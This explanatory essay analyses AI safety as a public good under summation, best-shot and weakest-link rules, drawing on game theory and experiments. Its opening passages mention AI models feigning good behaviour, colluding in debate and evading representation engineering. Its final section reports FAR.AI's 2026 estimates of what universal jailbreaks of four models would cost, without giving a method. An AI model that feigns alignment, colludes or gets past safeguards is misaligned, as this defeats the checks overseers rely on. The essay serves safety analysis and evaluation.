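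The cheapest techniques had the most failure conditions in common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a variant uses ratings from another AI system instead. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that these three share almost all their failure conditions, because they all adjust a language model after the same kind of initial training. All three could fail if models learn early to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. Advances in capability could also undermine all three, but in different ways. Human raters could not reliably judge a model far more capable than themselves, while the other two techniques could fail if one generation of models were suddenly much more capable than the last. If three teams each improved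 one of these techniques, their work would be closer to one attempt than to three.

Other pairs complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems colluded. Collusion would not affect representation engineering, but a model that had learned to deceive early in its training might evade it. But Dung and Mai thought that all but one of the seven techniques could fail if a model applied its safety training in unexpected and dangerous ways. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they based it on reasoning about a small selection of techniques, without experiments. It gives a reason to doubt that current approaches fail independently, but it doesn't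 measure how closely their failures are linked.

The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies in a race are unlikely to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects might. An unpromising approach can be a good investment if it fails for different reasons from the rest. In the example of five teams with a shared idea, a sixth team using the same idea would raise the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, while a team with an unrelated idea and only a 10 per cent chance of success would raise it by 5 percentage points.

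### Recognising the best result

The best-shot rule also assumes that people can tell which result is best. Suppose five teams each propose a method for making AI systems safe, and each method has an independent 30 per cent chance of being sound. With a perfect test, the world would end up with a sound method 83 per cent of the time. Without a test, if people chose at random, the figure would be 30 per cent, the same as with one team.

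Now suppose that all sound methods pass a test, but so do half of the unsound ones. If people choose at random among the methods that pass, they adopt a sound one 46 per cent of the time and an unsound one 54 per cent of the time. With only one team, they would adopt an unsound one 35 per cent of the time. The figure rises with more teams because more attempts give bad methods more chances to pass. This is a serious risk for safety research, because a model that feigns good behaviour could make an unsound method look successful.

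Better testing recovers much of the loss. If every method also had to pass a second test, equally good but independent of the first, the chance of adopting a sound one would rise from 46 to 61 per cent. Money spent repeating another team's work to check it is therefore not wasted. Dasgupta and Maskin see no value in making the same discovery twice, but they call independent confirmation "a different matter altogether".

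Runners-up can still be useful, for example as a replacement if the leading method stops working. The good is then better-shot, meaning that the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones also count. Cornes and Hartley proved, for one standard family of preferences, that a better-shot rule has essentially the same equilibria as best-shot once it weights the largest contribution heavily enough. In these equilibria, one party contributes and the rest give nothing, even though their contributions would have had some value.

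With a milder rule, more than one party may contribute, but this can leave everyone with less of the good. Suppose two countries have 15 each, contributions x₁ and x₂ produce

F = (x₁^1.5 + x₂^1.5)^(2/3)

and each country maximises the square of its home spending multiplied by F. In one equilibrium both countries give 3, and F is 4.76. In another, one country gives 5, the other gives nothing, and F is 5. The two contributors spend more between them and get less for it. Cornes and Hartley show that this holds more generally in their model: if a group of parties can all be contributors in equilibrium, any smaller part of the group could also provide the good, and would provide more of it. The number of countries paying for safety research is therefore a poor guide to how much useful research there is.

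### One large team or several

Large upfront costs are the main argument for concentrating research in one place. A team may need computing power, engineers and access to advanced models before it can learn anything, and every additional team has to pay for these again. Scherer found that when the payoffs from research vary widely, the best number of attempts falls as each attempt becomes more expensive.

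Suppose a fund has 6 units to spend. Every approach has an even chance of being a dead end, independently of the others. If it isn't, spending m units on it finds the answer with probability 1 − e^(−m). Each organisation must also pay an upfront cost before it starts. The chance of finding at least one answer is then as follows:

| How the fund spends its money | Upfront cost of 1 | Upfront cost of 2 | Upfront cost of 2.5 |
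|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation, one approach | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Two organisations, one approach each | 68% | 53% | 35% |
| Three organisations, one approach each | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| One organisation, three approaches | 79% | 75% | 72% |

Three organisations have nothing left for research once the upfront cost reaches 2. At every cost shown, the best plan is for one organisation to pay the upfront cost once and pursue three approaches. It could also move people from a failing approach to a promising one, and share what each group learned with the others. Scherer notes that learning between projects strengthens the case for running them side by side. The groups would also have less reason to pursue the same idea, because they would not be competing for a prize. An organisation that pursued only one approach would have few of these advantages, as the top row shows.

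The case for several organisations starts with reasons to doubt the bottom row's assumption that one organisation would keep its three approaches independent. Its researchers would have the same managers, would probably read and trust the same people, and might share a mistaken belief that nobody inside could easily notice. If all three approaches succeeded or failed together, the chance of success with an upfront cost of 1 would drop from 79 to 50 per cent, well below the 68 per cent for two independent organisations. Managers would also have to keep supporting ideas they ranked low, and the history of the bomb project suggests that such rankings are unreliable. An organisation with no rivals would also have nobody of equal ability to check its results.

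The higher the upfront cost, the more of this risk is worth accepting. At a cost of 1, one organisation with three approaches does better than two separate organisations as long as the chance that its approaches all succeed or all fail together is below about 38 per cent. At a cost of 2, the threshold is about 84 per cent. Both thresholds would be higher if the separate organisations also shared assumptions, as Dung and Mai's analysis suggests they might. A fund could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by paying for one computing centre and letting separate teams use it, each with its own leaders and ideas about what to try.

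## Weakest-link: when the least careful party sets the level

Under the weakest-link rule, any party can lower the result by itself, but none can raise it without the others. Each party therefore has a reason to match the others' efforts, up to a point, whereas under summation and best-shot it has a reason to do less when the others do more.

In the running example, suppose the other four parties each supply 1 unit of effort. If the fifth goes beyond 1, the extra effort costs it something and achieves nothing. If it stops just short of 1, it saves effort at a rate of 1 per unit but loses 10e^(−1), or 3.7 per unit, in expected success. It therefore supplies exactly 1. It would keep matching higher levels up to 2.30, where a party deciding alone stops under the other rules too, and would stay there even if the others went on. If m is the lowest effort among the others, its best choice is

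x = min(m, 2.30)

Every equal level from 0 to 2.30 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If nobody does anything, nobody gains by starting alone. At 1 unit each, nobody gains by changing alone either, although moving together to 2.30 would raise each party's payoff from 5.3 to 6.7.

The highest of these equilibria is also the best the group can do. Raising the level by one unit takes 5 units from the group, because all five parties have to do the work, and the group's gain is 50e^(−x) per unit. Setting 50e^(−x) equal to 5 gives 2.30 again. Varian proves that the highest equilibrium matches the group's best level for any number of identical parties. But the five put in 11.5 units between them for a 90 per cent chance of success, while under summation 3.91 units would give 98 per cent.

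Hirshleifer thought the parties would probably reach the best equilibrium, since they all prefer it. He added that they could get there by taking turns. If the first party supplies 2.30, the others do best to match it, so the first party can safely supply that much. A developer that publicly adopts strict safety practices before its rivals might hope for the same response.

When the parties choose at the same time, each has to trust the rest. Suppose every other party will supply either 2.30 or nothing. Supplying 2.30 is worth the risk only if there is more than a 26 per cent chance that all four others will do the same, which requires about 71 per cent confidence in each of them. With 50 parties, the required confidence in each rises to 97 per cent. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, an experimental study, describes successful coordination under this rule as "far from guaranteed".

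### When one party cares less

Suppose that one of the five values success at only 2. It stops where 2e^(−x) = 1, at 0.69 units. The others have no reason to exceed that, so the best equilibrium gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of success. If the five decided together, each would stop at 2.13 units, where 42e^(−x) = 5, and the chance of success would be 88 per cent. Brooks describes a more extreme case, in which one islander cares so little about floods that he builds no dike and his neighbour gives up too. In the running example, this happens if any party values success at 1 or less.

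The reluctant party does as much work as everyone else and gets the level it wants, so it isn't free riding. This makes Hirshleifer's analysis less reassuring. According to a 1998 textbook he co-wrote, which Brooks quotes, there is "at least some likelihood" that voluntary contributions will reach the efficient level of a weakest-link good. But the textbook's two players are identical. When parties differ, the good can be greatly underprovided even with very little free riding.

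The problem grows with the number of parties. Varian considers parties that value success equally but have different costs. A larger group is more likely to include a party with low costs, which raises reliability under summation, and a party with high costs, which lowers it under weakest-link. Suppose every party values success at 10, and each has a 10 per cent chance of facing a cost of 5 per unit of effort instead of 1. A high-cost party stops at 0.69 units, like the party that valued success at 2.

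| Number of parties | Chance that at least one has high costs | Average chance of success, deciding separately | Average chance of success, deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 41% | 74% | 86% |
| 10 | 65% | 64% | 86% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 86% |

Companies and countries building AI differ in wealth, expertise and how much they fear a catastrophe, so Varian's result is a better guide to their situation than Hirshleifer's optimism. By the same reasoning, they have an interest in making safety cheaper for one another. In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) studied parties that do not know one another's costs and found that all of them benefit when even one party's costs are likely to be lower.

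Uncertainty about what the others will do can itself reduce effort. A party that values success at 10, but sees only an even chance that the rest will match any further effort, counts only half the gain from it. It stops at 1.61 units, even if all the others would have gone to 2.30. Talking beforehand can help, because the parties have little reason to lie. If a party exaggerates its costs, the level may end up lower than it wants, and if it understates them, the level may end up too high.

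### Standards and liability

A minimum standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. If the parties are alike, a standard of 2.30 requires nobody to do more than they would choose if they could rely on the others. If one party is reluctant, the best standard is 2.13, which lowers that party's payoff from 0.31 to −0.37, so it will comply only if it faces a penalty for not doing so.

Liability for accidents could make the least careful party take more care, but the form of liability matters. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm however careful it was, and in Varian's version the money goes to the other party as compensation. A fully compensated party has no reason to make an effort, since it receives the same amount whether the project succeeds or fails. Strict liability can still work under summation, because the liable party can do all the work itself. Under weakest-link,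 the liable party can't make up for the other's lack of effort, so the level drops to zero.

Varian shows that a negligence rule avoids this. A court sets a standard of due care, and a party owes damages only if the project fails and its own care fell below that standard. If the standard equals the joint optimum and the others meet it, each party does best to meet it too. Other equilibria remain, but a published legal standard makes the best one easier to find.

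A penalty much smaller than full damages would be enough, because a party can avoid it entirely by taking due care. If the penalty in the example were 2, the reluctant party would get at most −0.39 by falling short and −0.37 by complying, so it would prefer to comply. A fine of 2 for any failure, regardless of care, would raise its effort only to 1.39 units and the chance of success to 75 per cent. When a developer could never pay for the harm in full, a standard of care is therefore more promising than a fine. But somebody has to judge how careful the developer was, preferably before a catastrophe.

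### Paying the weakest party or doing its work

A government can impose a standard on companies within its borders, but another country has to agree to one. The parties in the example have plenty of room for a deal. Moving from 0.69 to 2.13 units each costs the reluctant party 0.67, while each of the other four gains 2.37. They could pay it to come up to their level, or do its share of the work themselves:

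| Arrangement | Effort by or for each party | Chance of success | Payoff of each keen party | Payoff of the reluctant party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.69 | 50% | 4.31 | 0.31 |
| Each keen party pays 0.25 if the reluctant one supplies 2.13 | 2.13 | 88% | 6.43 | 0.63 |
| The keen parties do all the reluctant party's work | 2.08 | 87.5% | 6.15 | 1.75 |

The payment has to be conditional. An unconditional gift would achieve nothing here, because the reluctant party wants 0.69 units however much money it has. Doing only part of its work for it would not help either, because if the four supply half a unit on its behalf, it cuts its own effort by half a unit. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) notes that help in kind basically turns a weakest-link problem into a summation one. The prospect of payment also gives parties a reason to exaggerate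 their reluctance.

A country may do little because it is poor, even though it cares as much as its neighbours. Unconditional money can then help, because a country wants more of the public good as it gets richer. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, asked when a selfish donor would give it. The donor gives up the money and then has to match the poorer country's larger contribution, so it gains only if the improvement in the public good is worth more to it than both costs combined.

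Suppose one country has 20 and another has 4, and each wants to maximise its home spending multiplied by the level of the public good. The poorer country spends 2 on the good, the richer one matches it, and their scores are 4 and 36. If the richer country gives the poorer one 4, the poorer one has 8 and spends 4 on the good. The richer one matches it again, so the level rises to 4 and the scores rise to 16 and 48. The richer country's score is highest when it gives 4.

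The richer country can do even better by providing the good in both places. If it spends 5 on its own contribution and 5 on the other country's, the level is 5 and its score is 50. The poorer country spends all its money at home and scores 20. In the model in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), the choice between money and help in kind depends on the gap in wealth. With these preferences, the richer country gives nothing if the poorer one has more than a third of their combined wealth. If the poorer country's share is between 18 and 33 per cent, the two kinds of aid are equally good, and below 18 per cent help in kind is better.

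Timing also matters. Lei and colleagues report that Vicary and Sandler studied a game in which countries first decide how much money to transfer, then how much to contribute to the good in either country. They found that money could be better for both sides when the two countries were equally efficient at producing the good.

Lei and colleagues also tested the two kinds of aid on pairs of students in New Zealand, with amounts chosen so that both kinds should have worked equally well. Money produced more of the public good when the students started with 6.25 and 3.75, while help in kind produced more when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. When the richer students could choose, they preferred to give help in kind even when it was not in their interest, perhaps because they could see where it went.

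That concern is reasonable. Jayaraman and Kanbur note that a recipient can spend money on other things, and that a donor who attaches conditions needs a way to enforce them. They also distinguish research from its use. Developing a vaccine is probably best-shot, so a rich country can do the research itself and give away the results. But an immunisation programme is probably weakest-link, so the donor should also help poorer countries to run one. *International best-shot public goods and foreign aid* (Xu, 2002) corrected their conclusion that a donor should never pay the recipient to do the research rather than do it itself.

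### Agreements that members will keep

Each of the keen parties would rather let the other three pay. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) examines which agreements can survive this when any member may leave at any time. Members choose the level that is best for them jointly, and outsiders choose for themselves. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

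Parties need an agreement only if they differ, because the best equilibrium among identical parties is already the joint optimum. Without payments, an agreement between differing parties fails, because it can raise the level only by including the least interested party, which would be better off outside. Caparrós and Finus prove that with payments, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves everyone better off. No such general result exists for summation goods.

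A stable agreement may have few members. In the running example, an agreement among all five parties would collapse. If one keen party left, the rest would choose 2.08 units each instead of 2.13, so the party that left would lose very little and would no longer have to pay. The stable agreement has two members, the reluctant party and one keen party. They choose 1.79 units, the other three match them, and the chance of success rises from 50 to 83 per cent. This achieves 96 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation. When there is only one weak party, one willing payer can therefore come close to solving the problem, though each of the four keen parties would prefer that another paid.

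Larger agreements are easier to sustain when one party is much keener than the rest and none is far less interested than the others. The keen party loses most if the agreement collapses, and it can pay the others, who each need only a little. In Caparrós and Finus's four-party example, an agreement among the three least interested parties is unstable but becomes stable when the much keener fourth joins. Under summation, by contrast, adding members usually makes an agreement harder to keep.

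The conditions that make agreements stable also tend to make them less valuable. Suppose four parties value success at 8 and a fifth values it at 20. An agreement among all five is stable, but it raises the chance of success only from 87.5 to 90.4 per cent, because nobody was very careless to begin with. The world would gain most from an agreement when one party is far behind, but that is also when a broad agreement is hardest to sustain.

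### Risks that accumulate

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, say that strict weakest-link goods are uncommon among the problems countries share. They think weaker-link goods are more common, and give pest control and protecting networked computers from viruses as examples. With weaker-link goods, one party's effort can partly replace another's, so free riding returns.

In one example, two countries can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both supply 2, each ends up with 4. But either could get 4.5 by cutting back to 1, and the other would respond by supplying nothing. If neither country leaves its choice to chance, the only equilibria have one country supplying a single unit and ending up with 1, while the other supplies none and ends up with 3. When the returns to extra effort diminish more slowly, both supplying 2 becomes an equilibrium, along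 with six worse ones.

Risks from several developers can combine in a similar way. If any one of n developers could cause a catastrophe, and developer i does so with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here are some cases with five developers. The percentages are only illustrations:

| Risk from the first developer | Risk from each of the other four | Chance of a catastrophe |
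|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 2% | 26.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 0% | 2% | 7.8% |

In the second row's scenario, making the four careful developers perfectly safe would still leave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, while bringing the careless one into line with the others would reduce that chance to 9.6 per cent. If halving a developer's risk takes the same effort whatever the starting point, halving the careless developer's risk does about 12 times as much good as halving one careful developer's. The careful developers' remaining risk still matters, though, which it would not under the strict weakest-link rule.

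The weakest-link problem matters more as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, ten developers together produce an 18 per cent chance of one, and fifty produce a 64 per cent chance, even though all are equally careful.

These totals assume that the developers' risks are independent. Suppose that anything that defeats a careful developer's precautions would also defeat a careless one's. The total risk then equals that of the least careful developer, which is 20 per cent in the second row, and the weakest-link rule applies exactly. Shared flaws make several attempts at the same research problem less useful, but here they make the total risk lower than if each developer had different flaws.

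When the risks are independent, even identical developers do too little to reduce them. Suppose x units of effort reduce a developer's risk to e^(−x), and each of the five developers would lose the equivalent of 50 units of effort in a catastrophe. In the best equilibrium, each reduces its own risk to 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10.5 per cent. If they decided together, each would also count the other four's losses and reduce its own risk to 0.4 per cent, lowering the chance of a catastrophe to 2 per cent.

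## What people do in experiments under each rule

In theory, people should free-ride least under weakest-link, where a party that cuts back also lowers its own result, and most under best-shot, where all but one can leave the work to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on pairs of players under all three rules. They suspected that one reason people free-ride much less than the traditional theory predicts is its assumption that contributions always add together. When the players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions under every rule. When both players chose at the same time, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

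### Who pays under best-shot

In the best-shot game, the first unit of the public good is worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit is worth 5 cents less. A unit costs its contributor 82 cents. A player who expects the other to contribute nothing does best to supply four units, which cost $3.28 and are worth $3.70, for a profit of 42 cents. The other player gets $3.70 without contributing. If they take turns, the first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to supply all four units. Levine writes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* that this is more or less what Harrison and Hirshleifer found.

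The two players still do poorly, earning $4.12 in total when 12 units from one of them would have earned them $7.56.

Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, varied whether players knew their partners' payoffs. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players had swapped roles, so they could work out that their partners faced the same payoffs. Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in one role for ten games against different opponents, and told only some of them that both players faced the same payoffs. Among those who were told, no first player contributed anything in the last eight rounds. Among those who were not, usually only one player contributed, but Levine reports that more than half the time it was the first. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, add that by the tenth round, even in this group, the most common outcome was that the first player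 gave nothing and the second gave four units.

Levine also explains why first players might be slow to learn this. A first player who pays $3.28 sees the second contribute nothing, and never finds out that the second would have paid if the first had not. A government that has always funded safety research may likewise not know what its allies would do if it stopped.

The second players accepted a very unequal result, which people often refuse to do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Roth and Erev note that after ten rounds American players were still most likely to propose an even split. In the best-shot game, when the first player gave nothing, the second could have punished them by giving nothing too. That would have cost the second player 42 cents and the first $3.70, yet by the tenth round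 second players usually paid. A country that resents free riders may still finance research that it wants for itself.

### The three rules side by side

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015), in *Excludability*, compared the rules in fixed groups of four students in Valencia. In each of 20 rounds, every student divided money between a private account and a group project. Each then received twice the group's average, largest or smallest contribution, depending on the rule. The average rule is a form of summation, since each euro contributed brings every member 50 cents.

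| Aggregation rule | Average contribution, as a share of the money available | Public good produced, as a share of the maximum | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Best-shot | 35% | 79% | 70% |
| Weakest-link | 22% | 13% | 4% |

The last column uses the students' average earnings to show how much of the possible gain each group achieved. The possible gain is the difference between the most the group could have earned and what it would have earned by contributing nothing. Under weakest-link, the students earned about what they would have earned by keeping their money.

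Best-shot groups did much better, but wasted about 44 per cent of what they gave. Their four contributions added up to 1.4 times one student's money, while the largest averaged only 0.79 times. Inaction was a smaller problem. If all four had randomised as Diekmann's equilibrium requires, nobody would have contributed in 40 per cent of rounds. The actual figure can't have been much above 21 per cent, given how high the average largest contribution was. Goeree, Holt and Smith's experiments also produced less inaction than the theory predicts.

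Contributions fell over the first ten rounds under every rule: from 62 to 29 per cent of the money under best-shot, from 40 to 18 per cent under summation, and from 42 to 21 per cent under weakest-link. Only 12 groups played best-shot and six played each of the others, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

All these students had the same amount to spend. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions*, gave the members of best-shot groups unequal amounts. They concluded that the origin of the money might matter, though it had made no significant difference in their earlier experiment with summation. They suggest the results differ because summation calls for the same behaviour from everyone, whether players pursue their own interest or the group's, while best-shot calls for one player to act differently from the rest.

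### Weakest-link in pairs and in larger groups

The poor weakest-link result was no accident of the Valencia experiment. The classic study is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In groups of 14 to 16, each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without consulting the others, and received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own effort)

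Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only 10 cents. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is again a Nash equilibrium, and the one where everyone chooses 7 is best for all of them.

The main part of the experiment lasted ten rounds. According to Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, the lowest effort in each of the seven groups was 1 after the third round. But when van Huyck and colleagues had the same two people play together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7. Pairs with changing partners did not. When the experimenters temporarily removed the cost of effort for the large groups, four of six reached the best outcome, but effort collapsed again once the cost returned.

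As in the running example, each player needs more confidence in the others as the group grows. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worth the risk when a player with one partner is 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 16, the player must be more than 95 per cent confident in each of the other 15.

Weber brought together the results of several such experiments. After five rounds, they stood as follows:

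| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Two-player experiments confirmed Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link goods, as Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt point out, but success becomes unusual once a third player is added. These failures are more worrying because the players had identical interests and could gain nothing by free riding. Believing that somebody in the group might be cautious was enough to make them fail. The row for groups of six is discouraging for AI, since even a short list of leading developers is likely to be about that long.

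### What helps larger groups

Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, take a more cheerful view. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because experimenters have found so many ways to prevent it. Groups do better when effort is cheap, when the best outcome is worth much more than the safe one, and when they have more rounds in which to experiment. In one study the survey covers, players could announce their intended effort before choosing it. These announcements cost nothing and committed nobody, but they helped groups settle on the best outcome. In another, the experimenters charged a fixed fee to take part, and the failures disappeared. (Paying the fee makes sense only for someone who hopes for a good result, so it tells the others what to expect.)

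Weber puts less weight on communication, citing experiments in which large groups had trouble coordinating even when they could talk. He instead built large groups gradually. Two students began playing together, and others joined on a schedule that everybody knew, until there were 12. Groups that began with 12 members all fell to an effort of 1, as did the growing groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results. Several of the groups whose newcomers had seen them stayed above 1, and some kept to the highest level. A small group of developers with strict safety practices might likewise admit others one at a time, provided that the newcomers could see the group's record.

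Excluding the lowest contributor has mixed results. In a further part of the Valencia experiment, whoever contributed least lost their share of the public good, unless everyone had contributed the same. Average contributions rose from 31 to 88 per cent under summation and from 35 to 99 per cent under best-shot, where one full contribution would have been enough. Under weakest-link they rose from 22 to 44 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant and earnings did not improve. The excluded student's low contribution still determined what the others received. Contributions under weakest-link clearly rose, to 77 per cent, only when Croson and colleagues divided the excluded student's share among the rest.

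Exclusion worked much better when Riedl, an economist at Maastricht University, and his colleagues let players choose whom to interact with. Even large groups reached the best outcome, because hard-working players dropped the others, who then learned to work harder. But these players could escape the effects of a careless partner by leaving. A country cannot do that if an accident abroad would reach it anyway, so the Valencia version is closer to the problem of AI safety. Governments could still withhold something else a careless developer wants, such as access to their markets.

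Existing relationships also affect how well groups coordinate. The economist Chris Starmer and his colleagues at Nottingham measured how close the members of real groups felt to one another, and found that very close groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes. They replicated the result in a preregistered study. Closeness seemed to work mainly by changing what members expected of one another, rather than by making them more generous. Rivals who don't like one another may therefore still come to trust one another's safety practices, for instance if outsiders can inspect those practices.

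### From students to companies and governments

Companies and governments have advantages over the students. They can talk at length, sign contracts, and deal with the same partners for years, which brings them closer to the conditions in which Devetag and Ortmann found that groups succeeded. They also employ people to think about what the others will do. Under best-shot, where the Valencia groups wasted so much by duplicating one another's contributions, a conversation beforehand might prevent most of the waste.

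The difference in stakes is harder to account for. The students in Valencia earned about 16 euros each, and a group that did badly in one round could try again in the next. Higher stakes might make parties more careful, but they also mean that relying on somebody who fails does more harm. If a catastrophe is irreversible, the parties may have no later chance to apply what they learned.

Developers also don't know how much care is enough, whereas participants in the laboratory have a payoff table showing exactly what each level of effort will bring. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* describes related work by Barrett and Dannenberg on climate change, which uses the summation rule. A known danger threshold can help people coordinate their contributions, but uncertainty about its location substantially reduces their chances of success. Nobody has yet identified such a threshold for AI.

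Competition could make matters worse, but the weakest-link experiments did not test this because players earned nothing by beating one another. Suppose everyone in van Huyck and colleagues' game chooses 7. A player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents from the lower minimum, so has no reason to do it. If the player who made the least effort also won a prize of more than 10 cents, dropping to 6 would pay, and 7 would no longer be an equilibrium. A developer that cuts its testing short and reaches the market first may win a prize of this kind, so even developers that trust one another in everything else could doubt that their rivals will test fully.

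## From shared research to every developer's practice

Participants in an experiment know which aggregation rule applies to them, but people working on AI safety have to work it out, and it differs between tasks. Blomquist and colleagues, a group from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, sorted some of the tasks in March 2025. They put shared standards for assessing safety under aggregate effort, their name for summation, and compared them to the rules against ozone-destroying chemicals. They put basic safety capability and monitoring under weakest-link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease can start in one country and spread to the rest. Their best-shot category covers breakthroughs such as better formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

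Assessment standards fit summation poorly. The world needs one good standard more than thirty partial ones, so writing it is closer to a best-shot task. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. One permissive country is enough to cause that, so applying the standard is a weakest-link task. For best-shot goods, they would concentrate resources on key technical problems, but only while making sure that the solutions can reach everyone.

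Four years earlier, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarised a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum that used more distinctions. Besides asking whether a problem depends on one actor or many, they asked whether anyone can be excluded from the benefits, whether one party's use leaves less for others, and whether each party's interests match the group's. The last distinction matters most for safety practice. Developers agree fairly easily on a common platform because they all gain from compatibility, but trust alone won't persuade a developer in a race to run a test it would gain by skipping.

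### A model with two stages

Neither classification describes how research and practice combine. The following model does, but it is only an illustration, and neither the model nor its numbers come from the literature. Let K, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the danger that the best known methods would remove if a developer used them fully. Research produces K, under either summation or best-shot. Developer i then puts a share aᵢ of that protection into practice. If the least careful developer sets the level for everyone, overall safety is

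S = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) × K

Suppose three developers have adoption of 1, 0.9 and 0.3, and K is 0.5.

| Change | Knowledge | Lowest adoption | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Research improves | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| The laggard catches up | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Better research adds 0.12 and better adoption adds 0.30, so research is better value only if it costs less than two-fifths as much as adoption. Doing both adds 0.66, more than the 0.42 from adding their separate effects, because each gain in knowledge does more good once the lagging developer uses it.

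A party that lags behind also gives everyone less reason to fund research. In the running example, let F units of research produce K = 1 − e^(−F). If the least careful party uses only a fraction a of the results, a party deciding alone stops funding research where 10a · e^(−F) = 1.

| Lowest adoption | Research, deciding separately | Safety | Research, deciding together | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
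| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 3.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 2.71 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.08 |

In every row, deciding together about research raises safety by 0.08. Raising the lowest adoption from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.60 to safety even if the parties still decide separately, partly because they then pay for twice as much research. At an adoption of 0.1 or less, no party would pay for any research on its own.

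Raising adoption loses its advantage when knowledge is scarce, since safety can never exceed K. If K were 0.05, raising the laggard's adoption to 0.9 would increase safety from 0.015 to 0.045. Raising K to 0.5 without changing the laggard's adoption would increase it to 0.15. If no adequate method exists yet, a rule requiring every developer to use the best available one will cost money and may reassure people, but it won't make them much safer.

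The number of laggards also matters, because research has to succeed only once but every laggard has to change. Under the strict minimum rule, converting nine out of ten achieves nothing. With ten laggards, research would be the better investment even if it cost nearly four times as much as converting one of them.

Multiplying adoption by knowledge also assumes that half the effort gives half the protection. But a safeguard with one large gap may not stop anyone who looks for it. In that case, the lagging developer's last improvements add far more protection than its first.

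### Evidence from tests of safeguards

The most direct evidence on adoption concerns misuse. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested whether outsiders could get past the safeguards of four leading models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results as estimates of what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as a way past the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

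Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the fields tested, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one by the same method.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard built entirely from defences that some developers already use in their products. A developer that falls short could reach it without waiting for a discovery. In the two-stage model's terms, knowledge about preventing this kind of misuse was already substantial in July 2026, but the lowest adoption was far below 1. FAR.AI thinks better engineering and reasonable investment would have closed the gap.

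The comparison covers four models at one point in time, and the costs do not convert into shares of adoption. xAI's $58 is 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's $14,000, but this does not mean xAI had adopted 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic had. A skilled attacker would also do better than these figures suggest, since expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI acknowledges in its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

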